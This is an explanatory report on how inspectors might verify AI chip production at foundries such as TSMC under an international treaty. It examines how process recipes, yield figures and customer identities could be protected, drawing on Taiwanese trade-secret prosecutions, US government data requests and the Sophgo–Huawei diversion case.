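# Foundry trade secrets and the verification of AI chip production

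## What a foundry makes and what an inspector would have to confirm

A semiconductor foundry is a company that makes computer chips to other companies' designs. Its factories, or fabs, build the chips on thin discs of silicon. Most of the processors that train and run large AI systems come from a single foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). This concentration interests researchers who want to limit AI by treaty, because inspectors could in principle count chips at the few fabs that make them, whereas algorithms leave little physical trace.

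Inspection is difficult because foundries depend on secrecy. TSMC, its Korean rival Samsung and the Chinese foundry SMIC guard the settings of their machines, the proportion of their chips that work and the names of their customers. An inspection could expose all of this to a competitor or a hostile state. International inspectors already visit chemical plants and nuclear facilities, but inspections of chip fabs are still only proposals, as are the protections that might make them tolerable. These protections range from limits on what inspectors may see to neutral third parties who hold the data.

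### From design to finished chip

Work on a chip begins at a design company such as Nvidia or AMD, whose engineers lay out billions of transistors in software. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that designers need a process design kit from the foundry, a package of technical data specific to the fab, to have a chip fabricated. They therefore need the foundry's help from the start, and the foundry in turn sees much of the design.

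The finished layout goes onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The fab then puts a blank wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across, into production. The industry calls this a wafer start and measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, other machines etch material away or deposit more of it, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The machine settings, materials and order of steps make up the process recipe. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies, each with the circuitry for one chip.

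A speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a die, so the manufacturer tests each one electrically. The share that work is called the yield. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go to packaging, often in a different building. Packaging is unusually demanding for AI chips because it has to join the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, high-end AI chips rely on a TSMC technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to do this. The packaged chips go through a final round of tests before sale.

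### A concentrated industry

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world foundry market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of nearly $40.2 billion. Samsung came second with 5.9% and SMIC third with 5.4%. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, put TSMC's share at 73% in the first quarter.

These shares cover all chips, including simple ones from old production lines, so they understate the concentration in AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips that go into AI processors at around 90%. They add that probably only two or three plants run the manufacturing process behind most of these processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only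 maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced plants use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three producers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and find no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. A newcomer would need all of these inputs, a plant costing tens of billions of dollars, and years of practice in raising yields. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, but they still think monitoring existing production is quite feasible.

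An inspector would have few fabs to visit, but those fabs don't make only AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The rest of the advanced wafers went into products such as smartphones, PCs and networking chips. To verify AI chip production, an inspector has to know which wafers are for AI chips, because a count of all advanced wafers would be about eight times the number that went to those four designers.

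### What draft agreements ask of fabs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, have written the most detailed treaty text. Their draft would ban large training runs and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. Under Article VI, which covers production, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants and their key inputs, and would track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Monitoring would start at fabrication and cover the production of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could cap the number of AI chips produced each year to stop any country building up the capacity for a sudden break-out. Production would stop at any plant that the technical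 body could not monitor.

The article leaves both the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that does not yet exist. That definition will be harder to apply in a fab than the draft's commentary implies. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix multiplication circuits. This is true of the finished product, but the memory is not attached to the logic die until packaging. Inside the fab, an inspector would have to recognise the chip from the layout on the wafer, which is the customer's design, or take the foundry's word for what it is.

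Earlier proposals give a little more detail about technique. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, wanted inspections to establish how many chips a fab makes and what kind. They suggested that inspectors could use floor area or the number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on output, and could examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, for any hardware features the agreement required. The bound would be loose for AI chips, since the same machines also make phone chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that fab inspections could enforce rules such as a maximum number of chips or a restriction to authorised designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and rates the whole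 package as highly feasible, with less than a year needed. The entry is only a few lines long, so the rating is best read as a first impression.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thought hardest about how a fab might cheat. Suppose that a state declares a fab and all its machines but under-reports what they produce. Baker lists three checks:

- Instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power systems, would record production levels directly.
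- Procurement monitoring would look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials, since extra chips need extra wafers and chemicals.
- Permanent monitoring of the perimeter and exits would look for undeclared shipments.

If the state also hid machines inside the fab, inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its declared plans. Baker describes the scheme as "not a policy suggestion". It is meant to show that methods already used in nuclear arms control could work. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, though chips are much easier to smuggle out.

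### The sum behind a declaration

Under an agreement of this kind, a fab would declare its output, meaning the number and type of chips it had made. The verifier, whether a state or an international body, would then have to confirm that the fab made no more AI chips than it declared. Making fewer would not break a production cap, so the verifier needs a reliable upper limit on the number made rather than an exact count. Finding secret fabs is a separate problem, mainly for intelligence agencies.

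Three numbers determine how many working dies a fab produces:

good dies = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield

If the fab makes several kinds of AI chip, the same multiplication applies to each and the results add up.

An invented fab shows the scale. It starts 10,000 wafers a month, all for one AI chip with a die of 814 mm², the size of the processor die in Nvidia's H100. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough on paper for almost 87 such dies, but rectangles do not fill a circle and the edge goes to waste. A common approximation, with *d* for the wafer's diameter and *S* for the area of the die, is

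dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

The fab therefore produces 630,000 dies a month. At a yield of 65%, 409,500 of them work, or about 4.9 million a year. The start rate and the yield are made up. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

The calculation simplifies real production. It assumes that fabs finish every wafer they start, although they scrap some on the way, and it ignores the time between starting a wafer and finishing it. It also equates one die with one chip, although some AI processors combine two or more dies in a package. Counting the dies that "work" is complicated too, because manufacturers often sell partly defective ones. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells the main version with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a few defective blocks can still become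 a normal product. Others end up in cheaper models. An agreement would have to specify which partly defective dies count as working, or a fab could declare a low yield and sell the "failures".

A fab could cheat on any of the three numbers. It could run wafers that it never reports. It could overstate the size of the die, though anyone could detect that by measuring a sample die with a ruler. Or it could understate its yield. If the invented fab declared a yield of 60% instead of 65%, it would hide 31,500 working dies a month as scrap. Small quantities matter because the draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A standard carrier, which one person can lift, holds 25 wafers, or about 1,000 working dies in this example. Anyone who diverted the dies would still need HBM and packaging to turn them into usable chips, and Article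 VI puts those steps under monitoring as well.

### Where the secrets enter

Foundries' secrets fall into three groups, and they bear on the sum very differently.

An inspector can count wafers, measure a die and look up a yield without learning any of the temperatures or gas mixtures in the process recipe. The recipe could instead be exposed by what the inspector sees inside the plant and what the instruments record. Baker's first check would put monitoring equipment on the machines that carry out the recipe. Baker raises the concern about a different measure, which is inspecting chip-making machines directly to see whether they build required features into the chips, and warns that this might raise stronger information security concerns than examining finished chips.

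Yield is one of the three numbers. The verifier needs it, or a substitute for it, to calculate working dies from wafer starts. It is the only figure used directly in the calculation that the foundry wants to hide.

The total does not include customers' names either, but they are hard to keep out of the records behind it. Leading-edge fabs also make phone and PC chips, so the verifier needs wafer starts for each product, and the product often identifies the customer. The number of dies per wafer often does too, because it depends on the size of the customer's die. The company named on the order may not be the one that will use the chip. Epoch AI attributes the components in Google's AI chips to Google, although Broadcom has long been Google's partner on them, and notes that Amazon has similar outside partners for its chips. A full production record could therefore reveal business relationships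 as well as quantities.

Published work on verification covers little of this. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found production tracking in six and fab inspections in three. Their own analysis assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. Wasil and colleagues suggest in one sentence that inspectors might receive limited access in order to protect trade secrets, but their example is a training run, not a fab. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. Article IV addresses this risk for AI developers by letting inspectors see training data only under supervision, logging their access, and barring them from taking data away. Article VI has no equivalent safeguards for a foundry's data.

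## Process recipes and yields as trade secrets

Most countries take their definition of a trade secret from Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. In the text published by Taiwan's intellectual property office (TIPO), the article protects information that meets three conditions. First, the information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it. Second, it must have commercial value because it is secret. Third, whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it, and protection lasts as long as it stays secret.

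A recipe for an advanced process easily passes all three tests. A yield does too, since the article protects information of any kind, not only inventions. Some production figures fail the first test. TSMC, for example, publishes its total wafer capacity in its annual reports, so that figure is not secret, although how the capacity is divided among products and customers may well be.

### Does an inspection end the protection?

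A foundry might fear that a court would later treat a visit by inspectors as disclosure, and American case law gives some grounds for this. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are case law examples involving the loss of trade secret status* cites a 1985 appeal decision, *Defiance Button Machine v. C&C Metal Products*, for the rule that disclosure by the owner, "even if inadvertent or accidental", ends trade secret status. The decision concerned a customer list, but later courts have relied on it in cases about other kinds of secret.

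The rule probably doesn't apply to a well-run inspection. The first TRIPS test is whether the industry generally knows the information, and showing it to a few inspectors sworn to secrecy wouldn't make it generally known. Companies also routinely share secrets under contract. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists confidentiality agreements with business partners among the reasonable steps an owner can take to protect a secret. In one of its examples, a company licenses a secret manufacturing process to another firm, which could be liable if one of its employees leaked it. Governments receive secrets on similar terms. According to O'Reilly's *Disclosure to Government Agencies*, companies that bid for American public contracts should mark their trade secrets, and the agency must black them out before releasing the documents. If it doesn't, the owner may sue it for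 wrongfully taking property.

Legal protection is weakest when it comes to a remedy for leaks by inspectors. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a foundry might be able to sue only the individual inspector, who has gone home to an unsympathetic country. Article 39 does protect some data submitted to governments, but only test data for medicines and agricultural chemicals. A treaty could protect the secrets' legal status, and so the foundry's claim in court, by declaring that access under its terms does not count as disclosure and by binding every inspector to confidentiality. Even then, a competitor would still know whatever an inspector had passed on.

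### What a recipe contains

A leading-edge logic chip goes through a thousand or more steps over about three months, and each step has its own settings. For a single etching step, engineers choose the gases and their flow rates, the pressure and temperature in the chamber, the radio power that turns the gas into plasma, and the duration. A change in one step can upset another much later, so the order and combination of steps matter as much as any individual setting. The foundry's files also record how far each setting may drift, how often to clean the chamber, and which experiments failed. Taiwan's law on core technologies also defines chipmaking technology broadly. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that the definition covers manufacturing technology for processes below 14 nanometres, together with the key gases, chemicals and equipment.

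Patents reveal little about process recipes, because the owner decides what to patent. IPPT's *Trade Secrets* explains that the inventor of a manufacturing method can either patent it, which means publishing enough for others to carry it out, or keep it secret. Secrecy is often the better option for a process step. If the step leaves no mark on the finished chip, a patent owner can hardly prove that a competitor is using it.

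Marlin, an Irish patent-licensing company, acquired more than 800 patents and applications from the Taiwanese foundry UMC. In 2025, Marlin and a sister company brought complaints in the United States against TSMC and several of its customers. Marlin picked patents whose infringement it could prove by taking apart a phone. The patent lawyer Chen (2026), in *聯電的專利，為何回頭咬了台積電？*, points out that a microscope image of a finished chip's cross-section could provide the evidence for all five patents at issue.

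A teardown of a chip shows the width of a transistor's parts, the number of layers and many of the materials. It gives only hints about pressures, temperatures and the order of steps. It does not reveal the yield, because a working chip carries no trace of the dies that failed.

### What a visitor could carry away

A trained visitor to a fab could learn some of what a teardown doesn't reveal. They could recognise the maker and model of the chip-making machines, and so know roughly what the machines can do. Labels on gas cabinets and chemical lines identify materials. The layout shows which kinds of machine the fab has most of, and a control screen may display the process settings.

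A visitor can count a fab's machines at a glance and combine that count with the fab's declared output to work out part of its recipe. Suppose that the invented fab from the previous section, with its 10,000 wafer starts a month, has three extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. If each exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, together they make 172,800 exposures in a 30-day month, or about 17 per wafer started. These machine figures are also invented, and the result is an upper limit because the fab may use some machine time for development work. Competitors would like to know how many layers a foundry prints with its most expensive machines.

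Inspectors can remember details such as a machine's model, the number of steps, an unexpected material, or a yield shown on a wall display. They can't memorise a full recipe, which may have a thousand steps with a dozen settings each. Taking one would require files or photographs of files, so inspectors without phones or cameras could take away only fragments. They could still remember a yield, because it is only two digits long.

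### What thieves have taken

In the most important of Taiwan's criminal cases over chipmaking secrets, an equipment supplier's employee collected TSMC's secrets. The Supreme Court largely closed the case on 30 July 2026. The employee, Chen Li-ming, had been a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the marketing department of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese manufacturer of chip-making machines. Tokyo Electron is a trusted TSMC supplier and, according to the Taipei Times (2025), won a TSMC performance award in 2024. Prosecutors said Chen wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that they would qualify for the mass production of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips.

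According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked two former colleagues, from August 2023, to open internal files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with an unsuspecting colleague's account, photographed confidential data and sent it to Chen Li-ming. The material included details of the 2-nanometre process and experimental results. Bruyas adds that Chen Wei-chieh had also obtained data on the 14-angstrom process, a later generation that TSMC plans to put into production in 2028.

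TSMC noticed abnormal access to its files and filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court ruled in April 2026. The outcomes below come from Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) and, for the appeals, from *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* by Central News Agency reporter 謝 (2026).

| Defendant | Part in the case | Outcome |
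|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer at Tokyo Electron Taiwan; collected the files | 10 years, final |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer; used a colleague's login | 6 years, final |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer; opened files for Chen Li-ming | 3 years, final |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer; opened files for Chen Li-ming | 2 years, final |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee; deleted the photographs | 10 months, suspended; appeal still open on 30 July 2026 |
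| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | Fine of NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), suspended if it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury |

The supplier's role appears limited. Prosecutors charged the subsidiary with poor supervision, and investigators found TSMC material still in its storage, but Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organisational involvement. The judge concluded that Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years in TSMC*. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than the subsidiary and its Japanese parent, and that the subsidiary was not a competitor. Both companies had reason to play down the damage, since they had settled with each other and still do business. Even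 so, the court described the danger that a wider leak would pose to Taiwan's competitiveness, not a measured loss.

In the second case, which involves China, prosecutors announced the indictment of one person on 20 July 2026. Their press release, as summarised by 謝 (2026) in *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年*, identifies the defendant as a former TSMC deputy manager surnamed Chen. Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* also describes a single defendant. The DIGITIMES reporter Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, wrote that prosecutors had charged four former TSMC employees. The release mentions that investigators questioned three people and made checks on a fourth, which may explain the higher figure.

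According to prosecutors, this Chen and a Hong Kong passport holder named Ding Xiaohu planned between May 2023 and February 2024 to set up a semiconductor materials company in China and staff it with Taiwanese engineers. Chen allegedly copied 21 TSMC documents on processes and materials and took them home to study so he could convince Chinese investors and experts of his technical knowledge. TSMC recovered every copy before anyone could use them in China. Domino Theory's *Taiwan Issues First National Security Indictment for TSMC Leak to China* attributes the discovery to irregularities in his use of the company's internal storage. Prosecutors dropped the case against Ding, who died during the investigation, and are seeking seven years in prison for Chen.

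A third indictment followed in August. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026) reports that a former senior engineer at Nanya Technology, a memory manufacturer, allegedly filmed confidential information in the hope of getting a well-paid job in China.

None of the accused in these cases was an inspector, so the cases are weak evidence about how much an inspection would leak, though they are good evidence that people want recipes and will risk prison for them. They also support the distinction between memory and files, since Chen Li-ming knew TSMC's yield work from the inside and still spent nearly two years gathering photographs. Leaks by inspectors could be harder to detect. TSMC caught both of its leakers through unusual activity in its computer systems, which would not record an inspector reading a screen over an operator's shoulder.

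### Why yields are secret

Yield matters commercially because a wafer costs about the same to process whether its dies work or not. Suppose each wafer costs the invented fab $15,000. With 63 dies per wafer and a yield of 65%, it gets about 41 working dies at $366 each. The cost per working die rises to $476 at a 50% yield and falls to $298 at 80%. A competitor who knows the yield and can guess the cost of a wafer can work out how far the foundry could cut its price before losing money.

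Customers could also use yield figures to bargain for lower prices. A customer that pays by the wafer bears the cost of the bad dies, and will ask for a discount if it learns that other companies' chips have higher yields. One that pays only for good dies will want a share of the savings as yields improve. Customers generally know the yields of their own chips, but the foundry negotiates with each of them separately and gains from keeping each from learning the others' yields.

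Yields also show how far along a new process is, because they start low and climb over months or years. Samsung or Intel could infer from a low figure that TSMC's next process is late and that its customers may be open to offers, and from a rapid rise that this opportunity is closing. A monthly series would reveal more than any single figure, and a production declaration would naturally contain monthly figures.

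### What one yield gives away

A yield for one chip also exposes other chips made on the same process. The simplest model treats fatal defects as specks that land on the wafer at random. If *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of a die, the average die has *A·D* defects. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events, then gives the share of dies with none:

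Y = exp(−A·D)

For the invented fab, Y is 0.65 and A is 8.14 cm². Solving for the defect density:

D = −ln(0.65) / 8.14 ≈ 0.431 / 8.14 ≈ 0.053 defects per cm²

If the same fab also makes a 1 cm² phone chip for another customer, that chip's expected yield is exp(−0.053), or about 95%. A 2 cm² laptop chip would yield about 90%. The earlier formula for dies per wafer gives 640 phone dies, of which about 607 work, so at $15,000 a wafer each working die costs just under $25. An outsider who knew only the AI chip's yield and the price of a wafer could therefore estimate what a phone company pays for its processor, even if that company has nothing to do with AI or the treaty.

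The model is crude because real defects cluster, so some dies have several while their neighbours have none. Engineers allow for this with the formula Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the AI chip's 65% yield implies a phone chip yield of 94% instead of 95%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Other errors come from what the yield includes. If the 65% counts dies that the designer sells with faulty blocks switched off, the true defect density is higher. If only half of the dies were flawless, the phone chip's yield would be about 92%. Some dies also fail because of a weakness in one design, and these failures don't help an outsider estimate the yields of other products. If such a weakness ruined a tenth of the AI dies, the estimate for the phone chip would rise to 96%. The calculation fails if the two chips come from different processes or from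 production lines of different maturity.

These corrections change the phone chip's yield by only a few points because it is inferred from the yield of a larger die. Inferring the AI die's yield from the phone chip's would magnify small errors, since a phone chip yield of 95% implies 66% for the AI die, while 94% implies 60%. AI processors are among the largest dies that any fab makes, so their yields are unusually informative about the other chips made on the same line.

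### The American request for yield data

Foundries have already argued with a friendly government over yields. In March 2023 the US Department of Commerce published instructions for the financial model that applicants for CHIPS and Science Act subsidies had to submit. The sample spreadsheet had fields for wafer capacity, utilisation, expected yields and selling prices, along with the costs of materials, labour and utilities. The department wanted to judge how much support each project needed. It also planned to make recipients of more than $150 million share part of any unexpectedly high returns, which it would measure against a forecast.

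South Korea's trade ministry complained that month that the subsidy conditions could infringe companies' management and technology rights. Park Jung-ho, then vice-chairman of SK Hynix, said the application was too demanding. Korean chipmakers worried that their figures might reach Intel or Micron, American competitors that wanted money from the same programme. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, called some of the conditions unacceptable.

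The companies still applied, and in late 2024 the department finalised awards of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC, $4.7 billion for Samsung and $458 million for SK Hynix. Neither side has published the financial models, so outsiders can't tell how much detail Samsung gave about its yields. The dispute therefore shows what foundries resist more clearly than what they will accept. Treaty verification would in any case require more from them. The department wanted forecasts for plants that were mostly unbuilt or unfinished, only one government would see them, and billions of dollars were on offer. A verifier would probably pay nothing, would want measured results from working fabs, and might share them with a rival state.

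### How long the secrets keep their value

Process recipes become outdated, and someone who has one may still be unable to run it. Both facts weaken the foundries' case for secrecy, more for some secrets than for others.

The patent dispute suggests that chip techniques remain profitable for a long time. UMC's patents came out of research between 2007 and 2017 on FinFETs, a type of transistor that TSMC has replaced in its 2-nanometre process, so the lawyer Chen thinks they don't threaten that generation or later ones. But the complaint asks for an import ban on chips from 7 to 2 nanometres, which Chen estimates account for 84% of TSMC's annual revenue. A process that TSMC has moved beyond could also be valuable to SMIC, which is several years behind.

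Recipes are hard to run, which gives foundries more protection. Intel has long had a policy called "Copy Exactly" for moving a process between its own plants. It reproduces machines, settings and even pipework because small differences can lower the yield. If a company with the complete recipe and its own experienced engineers needs to take such care, a start-up with 21 copied documents is far from being able to make chips. Chinese foundries also cannot buy the EUV machines that TSMC's most advanced recipes require.

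This is most true for newcomers. An established competitor stuck on a single problem could save months of experiments by learning one detail, such as which material worked or which approach TSMC tried and dropped. An equipment supplier needs even less. Tokyo Electron already understood its etching machines, and Chen Li-ming gathered information about how they performed in TSMC's process.

The argument that a recipe is useful only to someone who can run it does not apply to yields, since anyone can use a yield figure in a price negotiation without owning a fab. But yields go out of date faster than recipes. A year-old figure is a poor guide to current costs if the process has improved since. A verifier that accepted year-old figures would spare the foundry much of the harm from disclosure, but it would discover any cheating a year late.

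## Customer identities and the foundry's duty of confidence

The foundry owns its process recipes and yield data, so it can show them to an inspector if it accepts the terms. It has much less freedom to share what it knows about its customers. Chip designers give the foundry their layouts, product plans and order forecasts under confidentiality agreements, which it would breach by passing the information on without permission.

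### Why a foundry sells discretion

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another. Nvidia and AMD both depend on it for AI processors, and Qualcomm and MediaTek for phone processors. Each has to tell TSMC months in advance which chips it plans to make and how many, and would hesitate to do so if a rival might find out. TSMC also has a long-standing policy of not selling chips of its own design, so it has no product of its own that it could help by using its customers' plans.

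A customer's name can be valuable by itself, because it may show that a designer has switched foundries or signed a large supply deal. In July 2025 Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for a company it did not name. Samsung said in its stock exchange filing that the name would stay secret until the end of 2033, at the customer's request. Within hours Elon Musk wrote online that the customer was Tesla. As the party that had requested secrecy, Tesla was free to waive it, but Samsung was not.

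Order volumes reveal more than customers' names do. The invented fab from the earlier sections gets about 41 working AI dies from each wafer, so a designer that ordered 1,000 more wafers a month would receive about 41,000 more chips a month. At an invented price of $25,000 each, these would bring in about $1 billion a month. An investor who saw the order would know about the growth long before the designer reported it, and a competitor who saw every designer's orders could work out market shares.

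Wafer starts also reveal changes in a customer's sales plans early. Fabrication alone takes about three months, so a jump in starts comes at least a quarter before the chips reach buyers. A rival that learned of it would have time to cut prices or bring forward its own launch. A sudden drop would reveal weak demand just as early.

Samsung is in a more awkward position than TSMC because it also designs its own Exynos phone processors and sells phones, so an outside designer may be sharing its forecasts with a competitor's sister division. Samsung made the foundry a separate business unit in 2017, but it still belongs to the same company as the chip design and phone businesses. This helps a verifier in one way, because Samsung can disclose the wafers it makes for its own products without another company's consent. But the records of those wafers are harder to check, because Samsung keeps both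 the buyer's and the seller's. When an outside designer orders chips, two independent companies record the order, delivery and payment, and a verifier could compare their records.

### Who can release the information

Park reports in *Chipmakers balk at U.S. survey arguing information is secret* that chipmakers and their clients commonly sign non-disclosure agreements covering the details of orders. A foundry that wanted to show an inspector its order book would need each customer's consent or a law requiring disclosure. Commercial confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosure that the law requires, often on condition that the other party is notified.

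Foundries have a reason to prefer an order to a request. A foundry that volunteers a customer's name may have to pay damages, whereas a legal obligation to disclose it would usually protect the foundry. Whether an order from a foreign government or a treaty body counts as a legal obligation depends on the contract, so an agreement on AI chips would probably need each member state to write the duty to disclose into its own law.

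### The 2021 request

In September 2021, when a chip shortage was stopping car factories, the US Department of Commerce asked companies throughout the supply chain to fill in a questionnaire by 8 November. The questions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). The bureau is the part of the department that runs export controls. It asked chipmakers for:

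- the types of chip they could make, and annual sales for 2019 to 2021 by expected end use
- the products with the largest order backlogs, with each one's sales in the past month and the places where it was fabricated and packaged
- the top three customers for each of those products, and each customer's share of its sales
- lead times, inventories and any spare capacity
- how they divided up supply when demand exceeded capacity, and whether they planned to expand

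The list did not include yields, so the question about customers was probably the most sensitive one for a foundry. The bureau offered some protection by letting a company mark its answers as business confidential and file a second version without them for the public record.

Answering the survey was voluntary, but Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021) reports that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the administration would probably consider every option to enforce compliance, including the Defense Production Act. This Cold War law lets the president direct private companies to supply essential goods. A source at one of the companies told Park that Korean chipmakers would see the survey as obligatory.

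TSMC refused to name customers from the start. Its general counsel, Sylvia Fang, told reporters in early October that it "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021), a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain. Taiwan's economics ministry had already said that the island's chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An individual investor petitioned a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments. South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the scope of the request. But a Commerce spokesperson said that Intel, General Motors, Infineon and SK Hynix had indicated they would share the information.

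TSMC replied before the deadline. A spokeswoman told The Japan Times that its answer disclosed nothing specific to any customer. South Korea's finance ministry said the country's technology companies, including Samsung and SK Hynix, were preparing a "voluntary submission" and negotiating with Washington over how much to include. Local media expected them to comply only in part. Commerce never carried out its threat to use the Act.

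The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, gave totals and medians without naming any respondent's customers. More than 150 companies responded, including nearly every major chipmaker. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and the median inventory of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days to less than five. Commerce also identified the scarcest kinds of chip, which included microcontrollers from old production lines, at 40 to 250 nanometres, and certain analog and optoelectronic chips. Respondents named fab capacity as the main bottleneck.

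The Commerce Department praised the quantity and quality of the answers, but said it was following up with companies whose replies were less complete than their peers'. Some of its questions also received no public answer. According to Caixin, one purpose of the request was to identify possible hoarding, which would have required knowing who was buying each product. The department's published summary identified no hoarders.

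TSMC did not give Commerce the names of its customers, even though the United States is Taiwan's main military supporter and three of TSMC's five largest customers were American, with Apple alone providing a quarter of its sales. Commerce offered to keep the answers out of the public file, but this did not change TSMC's mind because its duty to customers covered disclosure to a government as well as publication. The Japan Times also noted concern in China that Washington could use material from TSMC and others to sanction Chinese companies. An agreement between the United States and China would raise this fear on both sides.

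The request still achieved its main purpose, because a median remains useful when some companies omit information. Omissions matter more in checking a production cap, because the customer that a foundry leaves out could be the one breaking the agreement.

### What names can and cannot catch

A verifier has good reason to want customers' names, because a company barred from buying chips can order them through another. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which US export controls had cut off from TSMC since 2020. The House Select Committee on China (2026) says the Chinese designer Sophgo had ordered about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The case had apparently not been settled by 6 August 2026, when the committee wrote that TSMC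 faced a potential penalty of $1 billion.

At the invented price of $15,000 a wafer, $500 million buys about 33,000 wafers, more than three months of the invented fab's entire production. At 63 dies per wafer, those wafers hold about 2.1 million dies before subtracting any that fail, which fits the committee's statement that Huawei obtained millions of them.

A list of customers would not have exposed the scheme. TSMC knew that its customer was Sophgo, a real chip designer with its own products, but did not know where the dies went next. The evidence came from someone taking apart a finished processor. A customer's name is useful to a verifier mainly as a starting point for asking who owns the company, what it sells and whether its sales match its orders.

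### The foundry due diligence rule

The United States responded by requiring foundries to ask some of these questions. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. They need a licence to export such a chip anywhere unless they can overcome the presumption, which they can do in three main ways.

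The simplest option for a foundry is to work for an approved designer, one that the US government has vetted. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon. The foundry can rely on what an approved designer tells it about a chip.

A designer that is not on the list can count as authorised if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and has no ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It must also agree to give the foundry information about itself. The foundry sends this information to the bureau every quarter, with a vetting form and the name, model and quantity of each restricted chip it has sold to that designer.

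The third way is for the company that packages the chip, either the foundry itself or one of 24 approved packaging companies, to attest that the finished product has too few transistors to be a restricted AI chip. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, puts the limit at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the date of export and whether the chip includes high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's H100, for comparison, has 80 billion. The count has to cover the whole package, because a customer could otherwise order several small dies and have another company join them into one large processor.

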